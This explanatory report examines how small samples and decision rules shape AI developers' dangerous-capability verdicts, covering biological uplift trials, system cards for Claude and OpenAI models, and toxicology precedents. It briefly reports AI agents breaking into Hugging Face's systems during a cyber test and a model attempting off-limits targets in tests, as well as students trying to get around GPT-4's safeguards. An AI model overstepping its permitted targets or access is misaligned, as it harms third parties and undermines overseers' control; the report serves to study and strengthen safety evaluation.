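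The researchers chose this analysis after they knew that few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned one. Other results also favored the AI group, which did better on four of the five tasks and was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. The largest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without (P = 0.059). One more success among the 77 people in the AI group would have lowered the P value to about 0.04. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference (P = 0.025). That comparison is less reliable, because people who drop out of one group may differ from those who drop out of the other.

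Hong and colleagues conclude that mid-2025 models "did not substantially increase" novices' completion of complex procedures but gave a modest benefit. For the main outcome, the claim of no substantial increase is too strong, because the interval extends to 2.62. They are more careful elsewhere, calling the trial underpowered, saying that the low completion rates limit what can be learned from it, and warning against using the results as an estimate of the worst case. They see the pooled upper limit as a useful bound on the average uplift per task, which policy discussions had lacked.

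Some explanations of the weak effect do not involve sample size. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, and the AI group's belief that the models were helping declined between the second and eighth weeks. The models also often gave wrong answers on one of the core tasks, and novices may not have been able to recognize the errors. If these problems fully explained the weak effect, a larger trial would have confirmed that the uplift was small, but 76 people per group were too few to distinguish a small uplift from a moderate one.

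The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, was one of the trial's funders and had a representative on the advisory board. The funders were consulted on parts of the design but had no authority over it. The trial was too small because its planners were too optimistic about novices, not because of the incentive to run small tests, but the result under a show-crossing rule is the same for both causes.

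### The dispute over OpenAI's GPT-4 trial

By early 2024, people already disagreed about how to interpret a small trial. OpenAI had recruited 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience and 50 students with at least one university course in biology. Half of each group could use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half could use only the internet, which made four groups of 25. Each participant completed five research tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat. Specialists who did not know which participants had used the model graded the answers for accuracy on a ten-point scale. The experts had a special version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions. The students had the standard version, and some spent a lot of time trying to get around its safeguards.

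With GPT-4, average accuracy rose by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students, and average completeness rose by 0.82 points for experts and 0.41 for students. OpenAI tested each measure on each task separately for experts and students, applied the Bonferroni correction, and found none of the differences statistically significant. It added in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested only that measure and so had not needed a correction.

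Invented but plausible numbers can reproduce the gap between the two answers. Suppose the experts' scores on a task have a standard deviation of two points, and the true uplift is 0.88 points. With 25 people per group, a one-sided test of a single task has about 45% power. Five measures, five tasks and two kinds of participant make 50 tests. If the correction covers all of them, the permitted error rate for each test falls from 5% to 0.1%, and power falls to about 5%. If the researchers instead average each person's five accuracy scores and run one test, and the correlation between one person's scores on different tasks is 0.3, power is about 75%.

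Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University, objected within weeks that the correction was inappropriate. It is meant for studies in which researchers try a great many comparisons without a clear hypothesis and report whichever one stands out. Marcus argued that OpenAI needed only one test because it had one obvious question, whether access to the model makes people more accurate. He thought the mistake was probably inadvertent but said it led OpenAI to underreport the risk. He added that no study can prove that an effect is zero, especially with only 25 people per group. Bloomberg had nevertheless reported that GPT-4 posed "at most" a slight risk.

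Some of Marcus's own statistics are also open to question. He points out that the experts with GPT-4 did better on all five tasks, which would happen by luck only once in 32 times if each task were a coin toss. But the five results are not independent, because each group's 25 experts did all five tasks. If the stronger biologists happened to be in the GPT-4 group, they would have raised its scores on every task. He also notes that four of the 25 experts with the model scored at least eight out of ten on one of the tasks, compared with one of 25 without it. If the model made no difference, a gap at least that large in the same direction would arise by chance about 17% of the time. The fourfold ratio justifies a follow-up, as Marcus says, but it is weak evidence that the true ratio is anywhere near four.

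OpenAI's report acknowledged that the trial could detect only very large effects. It also noted that statistical methods usually guard against false positives, while false negatives may be much worse when the question is whether a model is dangerous. It interpreted the results, whether or not they were statistically significant, as a sign that the unrestricted GPT-4 may help experts find information about biological threats. But OpenAI's headline claim that GPT-4 gives "at most a mild uplift" sets an upper limit on the effect, and a trial that would probably miss a moderate effect can't support such a limit. To support it, OpenAI would have had to publish a confidence interval that excluded a larger uplift.

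Walsh took a middle position, writing that both OpenAI and RAND, a research organization with a similar study, may have overstated their results, and that the same score differences could have been significant with many more participants. RAND had 15 teams of three write plans for a biological attack, with or without a chatbot, and found no significant difference. Each team produced one plan, so the 45 people supplied only 15 results. Partway through, RAND added a team with experience of language models, and its average score was almost double that of the corresponding teams. RAND concluded that who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had a model. When teams differ that much, 15 results are very unlikely to reveal a moderate effect of the AI.

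Hong and colleagues later handled multiple comparisons the way Marcus had recommended. They registered one main outcome in advance and did not correct the secondary ones, arguing that each task reflects a separate skill and that a correction would be overly conservative. A Bonferroni correction for the four secondary outcomes would have lowered the significance threshold to 1.25%, and the result for growing cells would no longer have been significant.

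### Anthropic's trials

Anthropic has run uplift trials for several of its models, with smaller groups than OpenAI's. Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes the trial for the Claude 4 models. Groups of eight to ten people, recruited through two contractors, had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources, and the other participants could also use Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded the plans against a detailed rubric. The institute listed no uplift trial for the six other companies it compared, including OpenAI, which had published its GPT-4 trial the year before.

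With eight to ten people per group, a one-sided 5% test has 80% power only if the true difference is at least about 1.2 to 1.3 standard deviations. A 95% confidence interval extends roughly one standard deviation to each side of the measured difference. If a trial this small shows a statistically significant difference, either the true effect is very large or chance has exaggerated the estimate, which is the winner's curse described earlier.

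Inconsistent grading would widen the interval further. Anthropic had outside experts grade a separate set of 33 questions on weapons knowledge, and the Claude 4 system card describes the results as highly variable because of the human grading. Uplift trials that rely on people to grade long written plans can have the same problem.

In the Claude Opus 4 trial, people with access to the Claude 4 models, and Opus 4 especially, "received much higher scores" than the control group and made substantially fewer critical errors, according to an Anthropic passage reproduced by AI for Less Suffering. In the models' *System card*, Anthropic considered the trial along with expert testing and automated tests. It could not rule out that Opus 4 gave the degree of help that calls for its AI Safety Level 3 safeguards, and it released the model under them. This is close to a rule that requires stricter safeguards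 unless the developer can rule out the danger. Under such a rule, small groups make it harder for the developer to avoid those safeguards.

More recent system cards report trials with trained biologists, who are closer to the attackers that Anthropic's higher thresholds concern. Anthropic measured an uplift of 1.97 times for PhD-level participants who used Claude Opus 4.5. Its card for Claude Mythos Preview reports a trial with 33 such biologists, in which the average score was 0.64 with model access and 0.37 with the internet alone. The difference is statistically significant, and the ratio is 1.73. This ratio depends heavily on the control group's score. If that group's average could easily have been 0.06 higher or lower by chance, the same score of 0.64 would give a ratio anywhere from about 1.5 to 2.1.

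*RSP Evaluations*, an independent summary of the Mythos Preview card, reports that participants averaged 4.3 critical errors per protocol with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with the older Opus 4.5. Opus 4.6 may really have been less helpful than Opus 4.5 on this task, but chance is enough to explain the difference. If the error counts have a standard deviation of 2.5 and each group has nine people, the standard error of a difference between two groups is about 1.2, slightly more than the gap of 1.0 between the two Opus models. The gap of 2.3 between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 is about two standard errors.

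According to the same summary, no participant produced a complete protocol, and in a second trial graders judged no plan to be both highly uplifted and likely to succeed. If 16 people used the model and none produced a workable plan, the true success rate could still be as high as 17%, by the same calculation as for a model that fails every item. *Claude Mythos Preview*, a companion summary, reports that Anthropic judged that the model had likely crossed its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons and had not crossed its threshold for novel weapons. It cites weaknesses in the model's scientific reasoning and its judgment of feasibility as reasons for the second conclusion.

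### Effects large enough for a small sample

Some effects are so large that a modest trial can detect them. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices with and without AI on computer-based biology tests. Accuracy was about 5% without AI and over 17% with it. The odds ratio was 4.16, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87, so even the lower end is a large effect. If each person contributed a single pass or fail, a trial would need about 105 people per group to detect a rise from 5% to 17%, compared with 435 for a rise to 10%. Fewer could be enough if each person answered many questions.

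The advantage of having AI varied by test. On one coding test, novices with AI averaged 0.778, compared with 0.167 for those without it. On a set of long virology questions, the group without AI scored slightly higher, at 0.582 compared with 0.534.

Novices gained a great deal on the written and computational problems in one study, but little or nothing measurable on the main outcome of the laboratory trial. Hong and colleagues suspect that benchmarks overestimate how useful the models are to novices, who may be unable to recognize a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Epoch AI argued in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that studies of people doing physical work are probably needed to answer the strongest skeptics of AI-assisted biological weapons. Developers therefore have to choose between an informative test that is further from the harm and a realistic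 one with too few successes to be informative.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) proposes another use for very small studies. Its pilot, which had no more than ten participants according to Hong and colleagues, asked people to carry out a complex laboratory procedure with or without ChatGPT o1. The pilot lacked the statistical power to produce a significant result, but the researchers observed where the model helped people and where it misled them, and identified points at which controls could hinder misuse. They recommend that future studies put more weight on how uplift happens than on statistical significance. Observing ten people closely can reveal a way in which a model helps, but it cannot show that the model provides no help, so this approach is better suited to designing safeguards than to deciding to go without them.

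### When small trials led to caution

Small trials do not always favor developers, and the Claude Opus 4 trial did not end in a favorable verdict. A group of eight to ten people was enough to raise concern because the measured effect was large and because Anthropic asked whether it could rule out danger. OpenAI also declined to treat the lack of statistical significance in its GPT-4 trial as proof of safety, although its summary sounded reassuring. Small samples clearly helped the developer's case in the public reading of the GPT-4 trial, and they would also help developers in the laboratory trial if someone took it as clearance for the models.

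These cases are limited evidence, partly because Anthropic chose the cautious interpretation though nobody outside the company required it. Large effects are also the easiest case, since any reasonable rule would require a response to them. When a rule applies only once a model is shown to have crossed a threshold, it is harder to say how long small trials would take to detect a danger that grows with each model.

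Suppose each new model adds uplift worth a quarter of a standard deviation, and a developer runs the same one-sided trial on every model. With 100 people per group, the power first exceeds 80% for the second model. With 25 per group, as in OpenAI's trial, that happens for the third model, and with nine per group for the fifth. Running a smaller trial would therefore delay stricter safeguards by up to three model generations. A small trial has the opposite effect under a rule-out rule, which requires safeguards unless the trial excludes a threshold crossing. If the threshold is 0.75 standard deviations, a trial with nine people per group would fail to exclude a crossing more than half the time even for a model that gave no help, and the developer would have to apply unnecessary safeguards. With 25 per group, that would happen about one time in six.

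## What developers' reports disclose and how they decided

Outsiders learn about sample sizes and decision rules mainly from the reports that developers publish with their models. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, checked three of these reports against STREAM, a list of what an outside reviewer needs to know about a test.

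### Three reports from spring 2025

Reed and colleagues chose the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro because they were among the most detailed available. Some other companies had published no report on their leading model, or too little to compare. The comparison covered automated tests of chemical and biological abilities, but not uplift trials or expert red teaming, in which specialists try to get dangerous help from the model. For most tests, two researchers separately judged whether the report met each criterion fully, partly or not at all. All three researchers then settled the differences and sent the results to the companies, which could object.

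The checklist has 23 criteria if each set of alternatives, such as those for human and automated grading, counts as one. For 16 of them, at least one report met the criterion at least partly on some test, and for eight of those, at least one met it fully. The reports met fewer criteria on any single test. OpenAI's met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for a test on laboratory protocols and 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions on biological risk. Anthropic's met at most 11 of 23 for any one test, and Google's at most 5 of 19.

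STREAM's criteria include the number of items, the number of runs and a measure of uncertainty. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all used some version of the same virology test. Google gave labelled confidence intervals but no scores from human experts, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave experts' scores but no labelled confidence intervals. Reed and colleagues list the number of questions among the details that a developer could copy from a benchmark's original paper, which suggests that developers reported some tests without even giving that number.

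The same virology test shows why the number of questions matters. In OpenAI's report, o3 and the earlier o1 both scored 59% on a version in which the model picks one right answer. SecureBio, which helped develop the test, later gave both models the version it recommends, which requires finding every right answer, and o3 scored 44% to o1's 35%. With 100 questions, a nine-point gap is about 1.3 standard errors and could easily be luck, but with 300 questions it is about 2.3.

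No report met the other seven criteria. One of these requires the developer to state which results would have changed its conclusion. Anthropic published a threshold for each benchmark, and OpenAI had "indicative thresholds" for internal use, but neither explained how the results would combine to raise the risk level. Without knowing which results would produce the verdict "crossed", nobody can calculate the power of the whole assessment, even with every item count. Reed and colleagues accept that developers may have good reasons to weigh the evidence as a whole. They ask only that a developer publish beforehand an indicative set of results that would signal a higher risk, which it could revise later.

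They also had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, but this has not happened evenly. After the releases of late 2025, thezvi complained in *Claude Opus 4.5* that Google's report on Gemini 3 Pro described tests without giving the results, whereas Anthropic published a 150-page report on its model but still withheld several results.

### A verdict on novel weapons

Anthropic's *System card* of 1 September 2026 covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of one model with stricter and looser safeguards. It includes much that the 2025 reports lacked, including numbers of runs, human comparison groups and the scores that would count as notable performance. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 had not crossed CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The threshold concerns whether a model can substitute for scarce, world-leading specialists.

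The automated tests suggested that Mythos 5.1 had crossed the threshold. In one, the model receives RNA sequences with measured scores, predicts the scores of others and designs new sequences that should score highly. Dyno Therapeutics, a biotechnology company, had set the same task for 57 people from the top of the American job market for machine learning in biology. Anthropic's criterion was whether the model's average over eight runs exceeded the 75th percentile of those people. Mythos 5.1 exceeded it on both prediction and design, and in one run its predictions beat the best human's.

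All eight runs used the same item, so they show how reliably the model does this task. They don't show how it would do on a different design problem, which is what the threshold is about. The human baseline is also a sample, and the 75th percentile of its 57 people could correspond to anything from about the 64th to the 86th percentile of the group they came from.

In the other automated test, the model judged which of 1,000 altered virus shells would assemble correctly. The shells were of a harmless kind that doctors use in gene therapy. Relying on its own knowledge, the model did better than a specialized protein model, which was the threshold Anthropic had set. The model passed both automated tests, but Anthropic calls them "necessary but insufficient" indicators.

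The deciding evidence was the judgment of experts who had worked with the model. They rated its help from 0 to 4, where 4 means rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median was 2. Two chemists rated the model as comparable to a knowledgeable expert, which corresponds to a 3, and a third gave it 0. A 95% interval for the average of the three chemists' ratings covers the whole scale. No expert gave a 4, but if each had a one-in-five chance of coming across an insight of that quality, a panel of ten would report none about 11% of the time.

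Anthropic also ran an exercise with Frontier Design Group in which five teams planned a crop's defense against an engineered disease. Each team had a PhD biologist, an expert in using language models, and 16 hours to finish. Two of the biologists specialized in plant disease, and the other three were general microbiologists. The specialists' teams scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best generalist team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task was impossible without the model. The organizers concluded that the model largely closes the gap in expertise between generalists and specialists, and Anthropic agreed.

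Five teams are too few to show much either way. Two specialist teams can occupy the five ranks in only ten ways, so even if they had come first and second, that would have happened by luck one time in ten. Here the small sample works against the developer, because if the exercise fails to detect a gap between specialists and generalists, the model appears to have closed it.

Anthropic nevertheless concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, because of weaknesses its reviewers repeatedly found. The model rarely produced a new idea, accepted badly framed questions, sometimes misreported what published studies had found, and presented guesses as estimates. A specialist would not have these kinds of failings, and the reviewers may well be right about them. But the red teamers used an earlier version of the model without refusal training, and Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses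 are more pronounced in that version. The company says this modestly lowers its confidence. It holds the verdict "with some uncertainty", which under a rule-out rule would have put the model over the threshold.

### A verdict on AI research

Anthropic no longer runs the automated tests it used to rely on to assess AI research ability. Recent models had exceeded the best human scores on many of them, so the results were no longer informative. It gave Mythos 5.1 the verdict "not crossed" mainly because its staff had used the model extensively before release and it did not seem close to replacing them, especially the senior ones. The company describes the model's typical failings, such as stating as fact guesses it could easily have checked, but does not report how often they occurred. In *Claude Opus 5*, thezvi had already objected to this approach when Anthropic applied it to an earlier model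 that summer, writing that the tests were saturated and the company was "going on vibes".

Anthropic reports an interval for its capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0, with a 95% interval from 158.2 to 169.0 based on 46 benchmarks. Anthropic calculates the interval by refitting the index 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks. Any two of these subsets share most of their benchmarks. For a plain average, this makes the interval about half as wide as it should be if the benchmarks are a sample of all the tests one might have used. The index is more complicated than an average, but its interval is probably too narrow for the same reason.

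Refitting also changes the scores. Opus 5 scored 162.1 when Anthropic released it in July and 160.7 in the September calculation. That 1.4-point drop is larger than the 1.3-point lead Mythos 5.1 now has over it. Anthropic correctly notes that such shifts are well within its error bars, so the index cannot rank Anthropic's latest models.

The threshold depends on the pace of progress, which is even harder to measure. Anthropic interprets the recent scores as a single jump in April 2026, with Mythos Preview, followed by a return to the old rate of improvement. If the index normally rises by 15 points a year, then in the five months from Mythos Preview to Mythos 5.1 it would rise by about 6 points at the usual pace and 12 at double that pace. The 6-point difference is about as large as the distance from the estimate to the end of its interval. Errors shared by all the models would partly cancel,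 but a handful of models over five months are hardly enough to distinguish the two rates.

CoBench, a newer internal test, is more promising. The model gets a snapshot of Anthropic's code, logs and messages from a past date and has to find the cause of a problem that the company's engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks that a model able to replace its research staff would score at least 85%, and Mythos 5.1 scored lower. Publishing this threshold lets outsiders check the company's verdict against it, much as Reed and colleagues had asked.

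Readers cannot see most of the other evidence. Anthropic withholds many of its internal measures of research speed as too sensitive to publish. It also says that these measures lag, so it would have difficulty detecting a very recent acceleration, and that it is less confident than in earlier assessments because there are early signs of such an acceleration. In assessing Mythos 5.1, METR drew on scores from 212 benchmarks that Anthropic supplied, a questionnaire, an interview with one Anthropic researcher and three tasks of its own over ten business days. METR believed that the model was probably unable to automate research projects lasting several weeks, and described parts of its reasoning as tentative.

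The table lists the main evidence for both verdicts, and its last column gives the rule inferred from Anthropic's wording. On novel weapons, the company acknowledges doubt and relies on its best judgment. On AI research, it relies on not having observed a sustained doubling of the pace.

| Verdict "not crossed" on Mythos 5.1 | Evidence | Items, runs or people | Interval reported | Rule applied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
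| Novel weapons | Expert ratings | A panel that included three chemists | None, but individual ratings | Best-estimate |
| | Crop-defense exercise | Five teams | None | |
| | RNA design | One task, eight runs, 57 people for comparison | None, but individual runs | |
| | Virus-shell prediction | 1,000 sequences, eight runs per condition | None, but spread of the runs | |
| AI research | Staff experience | No count | None | Show-crossing |
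| | Capability index | 46 benchmarks | 158.2 to 169.0 | |
| | METR's own tests | Three tasks | None | |

Anthropic applied a stricter test for AI research in its verdict than its policy sets. Under the policy, it is enough that automation is a plausible cause of the doubling. In the system card, the company restates the condition as an acceleration for reasons that "likely relate" to automation. It then bases its verdict on the absence of a "sustained, AI-attributable" doubling. If testers measured a doubling whose cause was unclear, the model might cross the threshold as the policy words it but not as the company applied it.

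### Asking the staff

Something similar happened with Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Section 2*, an independent summary of the model's system card, reports that the capability index had begun to rise between 1.86 and 4.28 times as fast as before, depending on where analysts placed the break in the trend. Anthropic gave four reasons for not attributing the change to AI. It could trace the gains to advances by human researchers. The index reflects the models that came before Mythos Preview, so it could not show that model's own effect on research. Early claims of large gains from AI had not held up when staff investigated them. The remaining reason concerned a survey.

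Anthropic's autonomy tests for Claude Opus 4.5, in late 2025, included an internal survey of model use, along with a set of hard programming problems and two suites of research tasks. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic asked its technical staff how much more productive they were with the model than with no AI. The geometric mean of their answers was about four. (A geometric mean suits multiples, so answers of 2 and 8 average to 4.) Anthropic nevertheless estimated that its overall progress had sped up by less than a factor of two, which would keep the model below the threshold. METR suspects that the staff overestimated their gains.

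Small numbers would make such a survey imprecise. If 20 people answered and their estimates typically differed by a factor of 2.5, a 95% interval around a mean of four would run from about 2.6 to 6.1. A yes-or-no question that nobody answered yes to would leave the same kind of uncertainty as a test without successes. If none of the 20 people thought that the model could replace a colleague, up to 14% of the whole staff might still think so. People who work together and use the same tools also tend to form similar opinions, so their 20 answers would provide less information than 20 independent ones.

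How productivity translates into progress matters more, and a larger survey would not help answer that. If staff are four times as productive in half of the work that determines the pace of research, and no faster in the rest, progress speeds up by a factor of 1.6. If the gain applies to three quarters of the work, the factor is 2.3, which is above the threshold. The verdict therefore depends on how much of the work speeds up, which the staff were not in a position to estimate and Anthropic had to judge.

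Outside testers could add little in the time they had. In their test, Mythos Preview rediscovered four of five key insights on an unpublished machine-learning problem and Claude Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. The testers thought Mythos Preview was a significant step up for real research. If the two models were equally good and the insights equally hard, Mythos Preview would still lead by at least two insights about one time in four.

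### Judging a model by its predecessor

For other models, Anthropic has relied more on comparisons between models. In the May 2026 *System card* for Claude Opus 4.8, it concluded that the model did not advance the frontier beyond Anthropic's most capable model. It later applied its verdicts on Mythos 5 to Opus 5 because the two were about equally capable, which thezvi found sensible but limited. Anthropic also says it may omit expensive work such as uplift trials for models that do not push the frontier, because the results are unlikely to change its assessment.

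The latest example is Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September 2026. According to its *System card*, Opus 5.5 differs only modestly from Mythos 5.1 in chemistry and biology and does not improve on several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below CB-2. In AI research it is at or slightly above the level of Mythos 5.1 but "far from substituting" for Anthropic's scientists, and Anthropic's internal measures again show no sustained doubling that the company attributes to AI. Anthropic therefore judged that Opus 5.5 had crossed neither threshold, but treated it as capable of helping with known weapons.

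METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 on five tasks over ten business days. It asked whether using the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. METR said the work was not meant to verify compliance with any particular threshold. It drafted the summary under an unpaid agreement, and Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR approved the final version. Anthropic describes METR's findings as consistent with its own verdict, which is a weaker claim than saying METR independently confirmed it.

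Comparing each model with its predecessor saves effort, but it can miss small gains that add up to a large one. Suppose the first model solves 50% of items, each release solves 4 percentage points more than the last, and the developer compares each model with the previous one on 100 items. A one-sided test at the 5% level would detect each gain about one time in seven. After five releases the model would solve 70%, and a comparison with the original model would detect the difference nine times in ten. A developer can avoid this problem by comparing every model with the same early model or with a fixed score.

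Revising a test can change a model's score by as much as the gap between models. Anthropic recently updated the virology test that Reed and colleagues discuss. Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56 on the old version, while Opus 5 scored 0.55 and Mythos 5 scored 0.59 on the new one. Anthropic does not consider these differences meaningful. It is probably right, but if so, neither version can show which model is better at virology.

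### When doubt counted against the developer

Developers have also chosen the more cautious option when in doubt, as Anthropic did when it released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3 safeguards in May 2025. Anthropic still does this for its threshold on known weapons. In its *System card* for Mythos 5.1, it writes that it is difficult to say with full confidence whether a model passes that threshold, and that it conservatively treats the model as having passed.

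The test results give this precaution some support. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology tasks, above Anthropic's mark of 0.80 for both. It scored 0.58 on the updated virology test, where human experts averaged 0.22. A third test measures whether the model can design DNA fragments that get past the checks of companies that make DNA to order. The model met every criterion for only one of ten pathogens, while even Anthropic's "low concern" level requires all ten. A model that succeeded with each pathogen 90% of the time would manage all ten in a single pass only 35% of the time. If Anthropic had relied on this test alone to show a crossing, it would have had little chance of finding one.

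In June 2025, as its models approached the High level in biology, OpenAI outlined the safeguards and further testing it planned. In July, it treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model met the definition. In December, after the jump in its capture-the-flag scores, the company was planning and evaluating as though each new model could reach High in cybersecurity, according to Axios. GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, was the first model it treated as High in that field. A developer that assumes in advance that a model is High gains nothing from running a small test, because an unclear result no longer postpones the safeguards.

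The August 2026 decision about Astra had greater consequences because it concerned the higher threshold. After a few days of preliminary evaluations, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical ability. It announced this the next day but gave no scores. It also extended monitoring for risky actions to every use of Astra as an agent, including training and testing.

On 1 September OpenAI went from "cannot rule out" to a positive finding, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) lists the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of building attacks from known flaws. Because the model might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI assembled a second set of 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on these than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and in the process found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts then directed Astra at a hardened browser and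 a hardened operating system, and it built working attacks on both.

The sample is small in one respect, because all the flaws come from V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. This is true of both the flaws in ExploitBench (41, according to Anthropic, which also uses it) and OpenAI's 20. The Critical definition refers to "many hardened real-world critical systems", and Qiu's results on programming tasks show that one project reveals little about others. The expert work added an operating system and a complete attack on a browser.

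However, a model without the ability has practically no chance of producing a working attack by luck, so a single success is strong evidence that the ability exists, at least for that system. A few failures do not similarly show that a model lacks the ability. OpenAI also reported that Astra never went after off-limits targets in tests where GPT-5.6 Sol had attempted to do so 56% of the time. How high Astra's true rate could still be depends on the number of tests.

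OpenAI says it delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened its protections. It does not attribute all of the delay to doubt about the threshold. A two-week pause in some training followed an incident in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cyber test. OpenAI released Astra despite the Critical rating. The system card for GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI, 2026) describes it as the company's first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity and the most capable model it has deployed broadly.

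Anthropic worded its assessment of a similar ability differently that same day. In the higher of its two cyber tiers, a model carries out operations autonomously and develops new kinds of attack. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.1 was getting closer to that tier, but "we have yet to see novel offensive capability". This wording fits a rule that requires evidence that a model has crossed a threshold, whereas OpenAI had asked whether it could rule out a crossing. The two models may not be equally capable, and Anthropic added safeguards against offensive use anyway. But comparing only the two labels reveals as much about the companies' rules as about their models.

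The same card also reports that a version of Mythos 5.1 without refusal training scored in the range that Anthropic associates with its higher tier for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classified the result as inconclusive because the test seems saturated and measures the effect on simulated people. Both objections are reasonable, but under a rule that places a model in the higher tier unless tests rule it out, this model would have counted as higher-tier.

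### Who chooses the rule

The written frameworks leave developers free to move between these positions. Anthropic's policy uses the phrase "if we determine" without setting a standard of evidence. OpenAI's definition of Critical covers what a model can do but not how to treat unclear results. OpenAI's internal indicative thresholds are more cautious because, according to a passage quoted by Reed and colleagues, they are meant to show that a model "may have reached" a level. Google's summary for Gemini 4 Argon is cautious in the same way.

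The thresholds also changed in 2026. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry in a tracker of company documents, compares two wordings of Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons. The earlier wording focused on a model helping moderately resourced teams that have expert backing. Under version 3.3, a model meets the threshold only if it could functionally replace world-leading specialists in developing such weapons from start to finish. Anthropic calls this a clarification. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists updated thresholds for novel weapons and for the automation of AI research among the changes since its previous report.

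Whatever the intention, the new wording could change a verdict. A model that greatly helps a team of competent biologists, as most participants in the crop-defense exercise believed Mythos 5.1 did, would arguably have met the old description. It does not meet the new one if the specialists still notice things the model misses. Raising a threshold also makes a small test look more adequate, because the model is then farther from the threshold.

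The precautionary cases show that developers do not always use doubt to their own advantage, but they do not show that any rule obliged the developers to act as they did. In one card, Anthropic applied something like a rule-out rule to known weapons, a best-estimate rule to novel weapons and a show-crossing rule to AI research. The safeguards for known weapons were already running, so a false alarm would have changed little. Crossing either of the other two thresholds would have required new commitments. Anthropic says it may spend less time determining whether a model has crossed a threshold when the corresponding protections are in place, which is a sensible use of its staff.

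But if the rule depended on the harm from missing a dangerous capability, novel weapons should get the strictest rule. The rules seem to depend instead on the cost of the safeguards, although so few decisions are weak evidence of a pattern, and some go against it. OpenAI restricted its work on Astra before it knew whether the model was Critical. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 wider biological safeguards than weaker models had, without declaring that either had crossed CB-2. By Zinner's account, Anthropic also declared the AI-research threshold met only two months after judging Opus 5.5 to be below it. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi had judged that Anthropic released that model at the correct safety level but that its decision process was breaking down.

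When a test stopped being useful, Anthropic relied more on its staff's judgment, though it also built CoBench. OpenAI replaced a test that Astra had maxed out with a new one, whose 20 items were enough because the model did so well on them. If it had succeeded on two of the 20, the exact 95% interval would have run from 1% to 32%, and OpenAI would have had to decide what to do with a model whose ability was unclear.

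## Experience in drug and chemical regulation

AI developers decide for themselves what follows from an unclear test result, whereas a regulator decides how to treat unclear results from drug and chemical companies. For decades, regulators in both fields followed practices that made a small study an advantage for the applicant, then noticed the problem and changed the rules.

### The no-effect level

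To decide how much of a chemical people can safely take in every day, toxicologists give groups of animals different doses and compare each group with animals that receive none. The traditional result is the no observed adverse effect level, the highest dose in the study at which the animals showed no significant harm. Regulators divide that dose by a safety factor, often 100, to allow for differences between animals and people and among people.

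In practice, "no significant harm" usually means that the difference from the untreated animals was not statistically significant, so a dose counts as harmless unless the data demonstrate harm. *A New Method for Determining Allowable Daily Intakes* (Crump 1984), written for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), gives the example of rats whose livers averaged 15.1 grams of fat without a chemical and 18.4 grams with it. If the standard deviation is 10 grams and each group has 100 rats, the gap is 2.3 standard errors, which is significant at about the 1% level. With 25 rats per group, the same gap is only 1.2 standard errors, which is not significant, so the dose could pass as a no-effect level.

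The harm at such a dose can be considerable. EPA's *Benchmark Dose Technical Guidance* (2012) gives 95% upper limits on the rate of harm when no animal in a group showed any: 31% with ten animals, 17% with 20 and 7% with 50. It also cites simulations and re-analyses in which the rate of harm at no-effect levels averaged about 5% to 20% above the rate in untreated animals.

To see how this affects the limit, suppose researchers test three doses and the same proportion of animals falls ill at each dose whether the groups have 10 animals or 50.

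| Daily dose (mg per kg of body weight) | Ill, 10 animals per group | Ill, 50 animals per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 2 | 10 |
| 40 | 5 | 25 |
| **No-effect level** | **20** | **10** |

Two ill animals out of ten, against none in the control group, would happen by chance about 24% of the time (Fisher's exact test), so the small study's no-effect level is 20 mg. In the large study, ten out of 50 is strong evidence of harm, so the level drops to 10 mg. Dividing by 100 gives the company with the small study a daily limit of 0.2 mg and the company with the large study a limit of 0.1 mg. The problem doesn't depend on exactly 20% of the animals falling ill in each study. If 20% of animals truly fall ill at a dose and none do without it, a group of ten fails to reveal the harm 88% of the time and a group of 50 only 2%.

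Crump, Allen and Faustman (1995), in *The Use of the Benchmark Dose Approach in Health Risk Assessment*, noted that spreading the same animals over more dose groups tends to raise the no-effect level, because each group becomes smaller. A developer similarly makes its model look safer if it splits its items among several tests and requires each one to show that the model has crossed a capability threshold.

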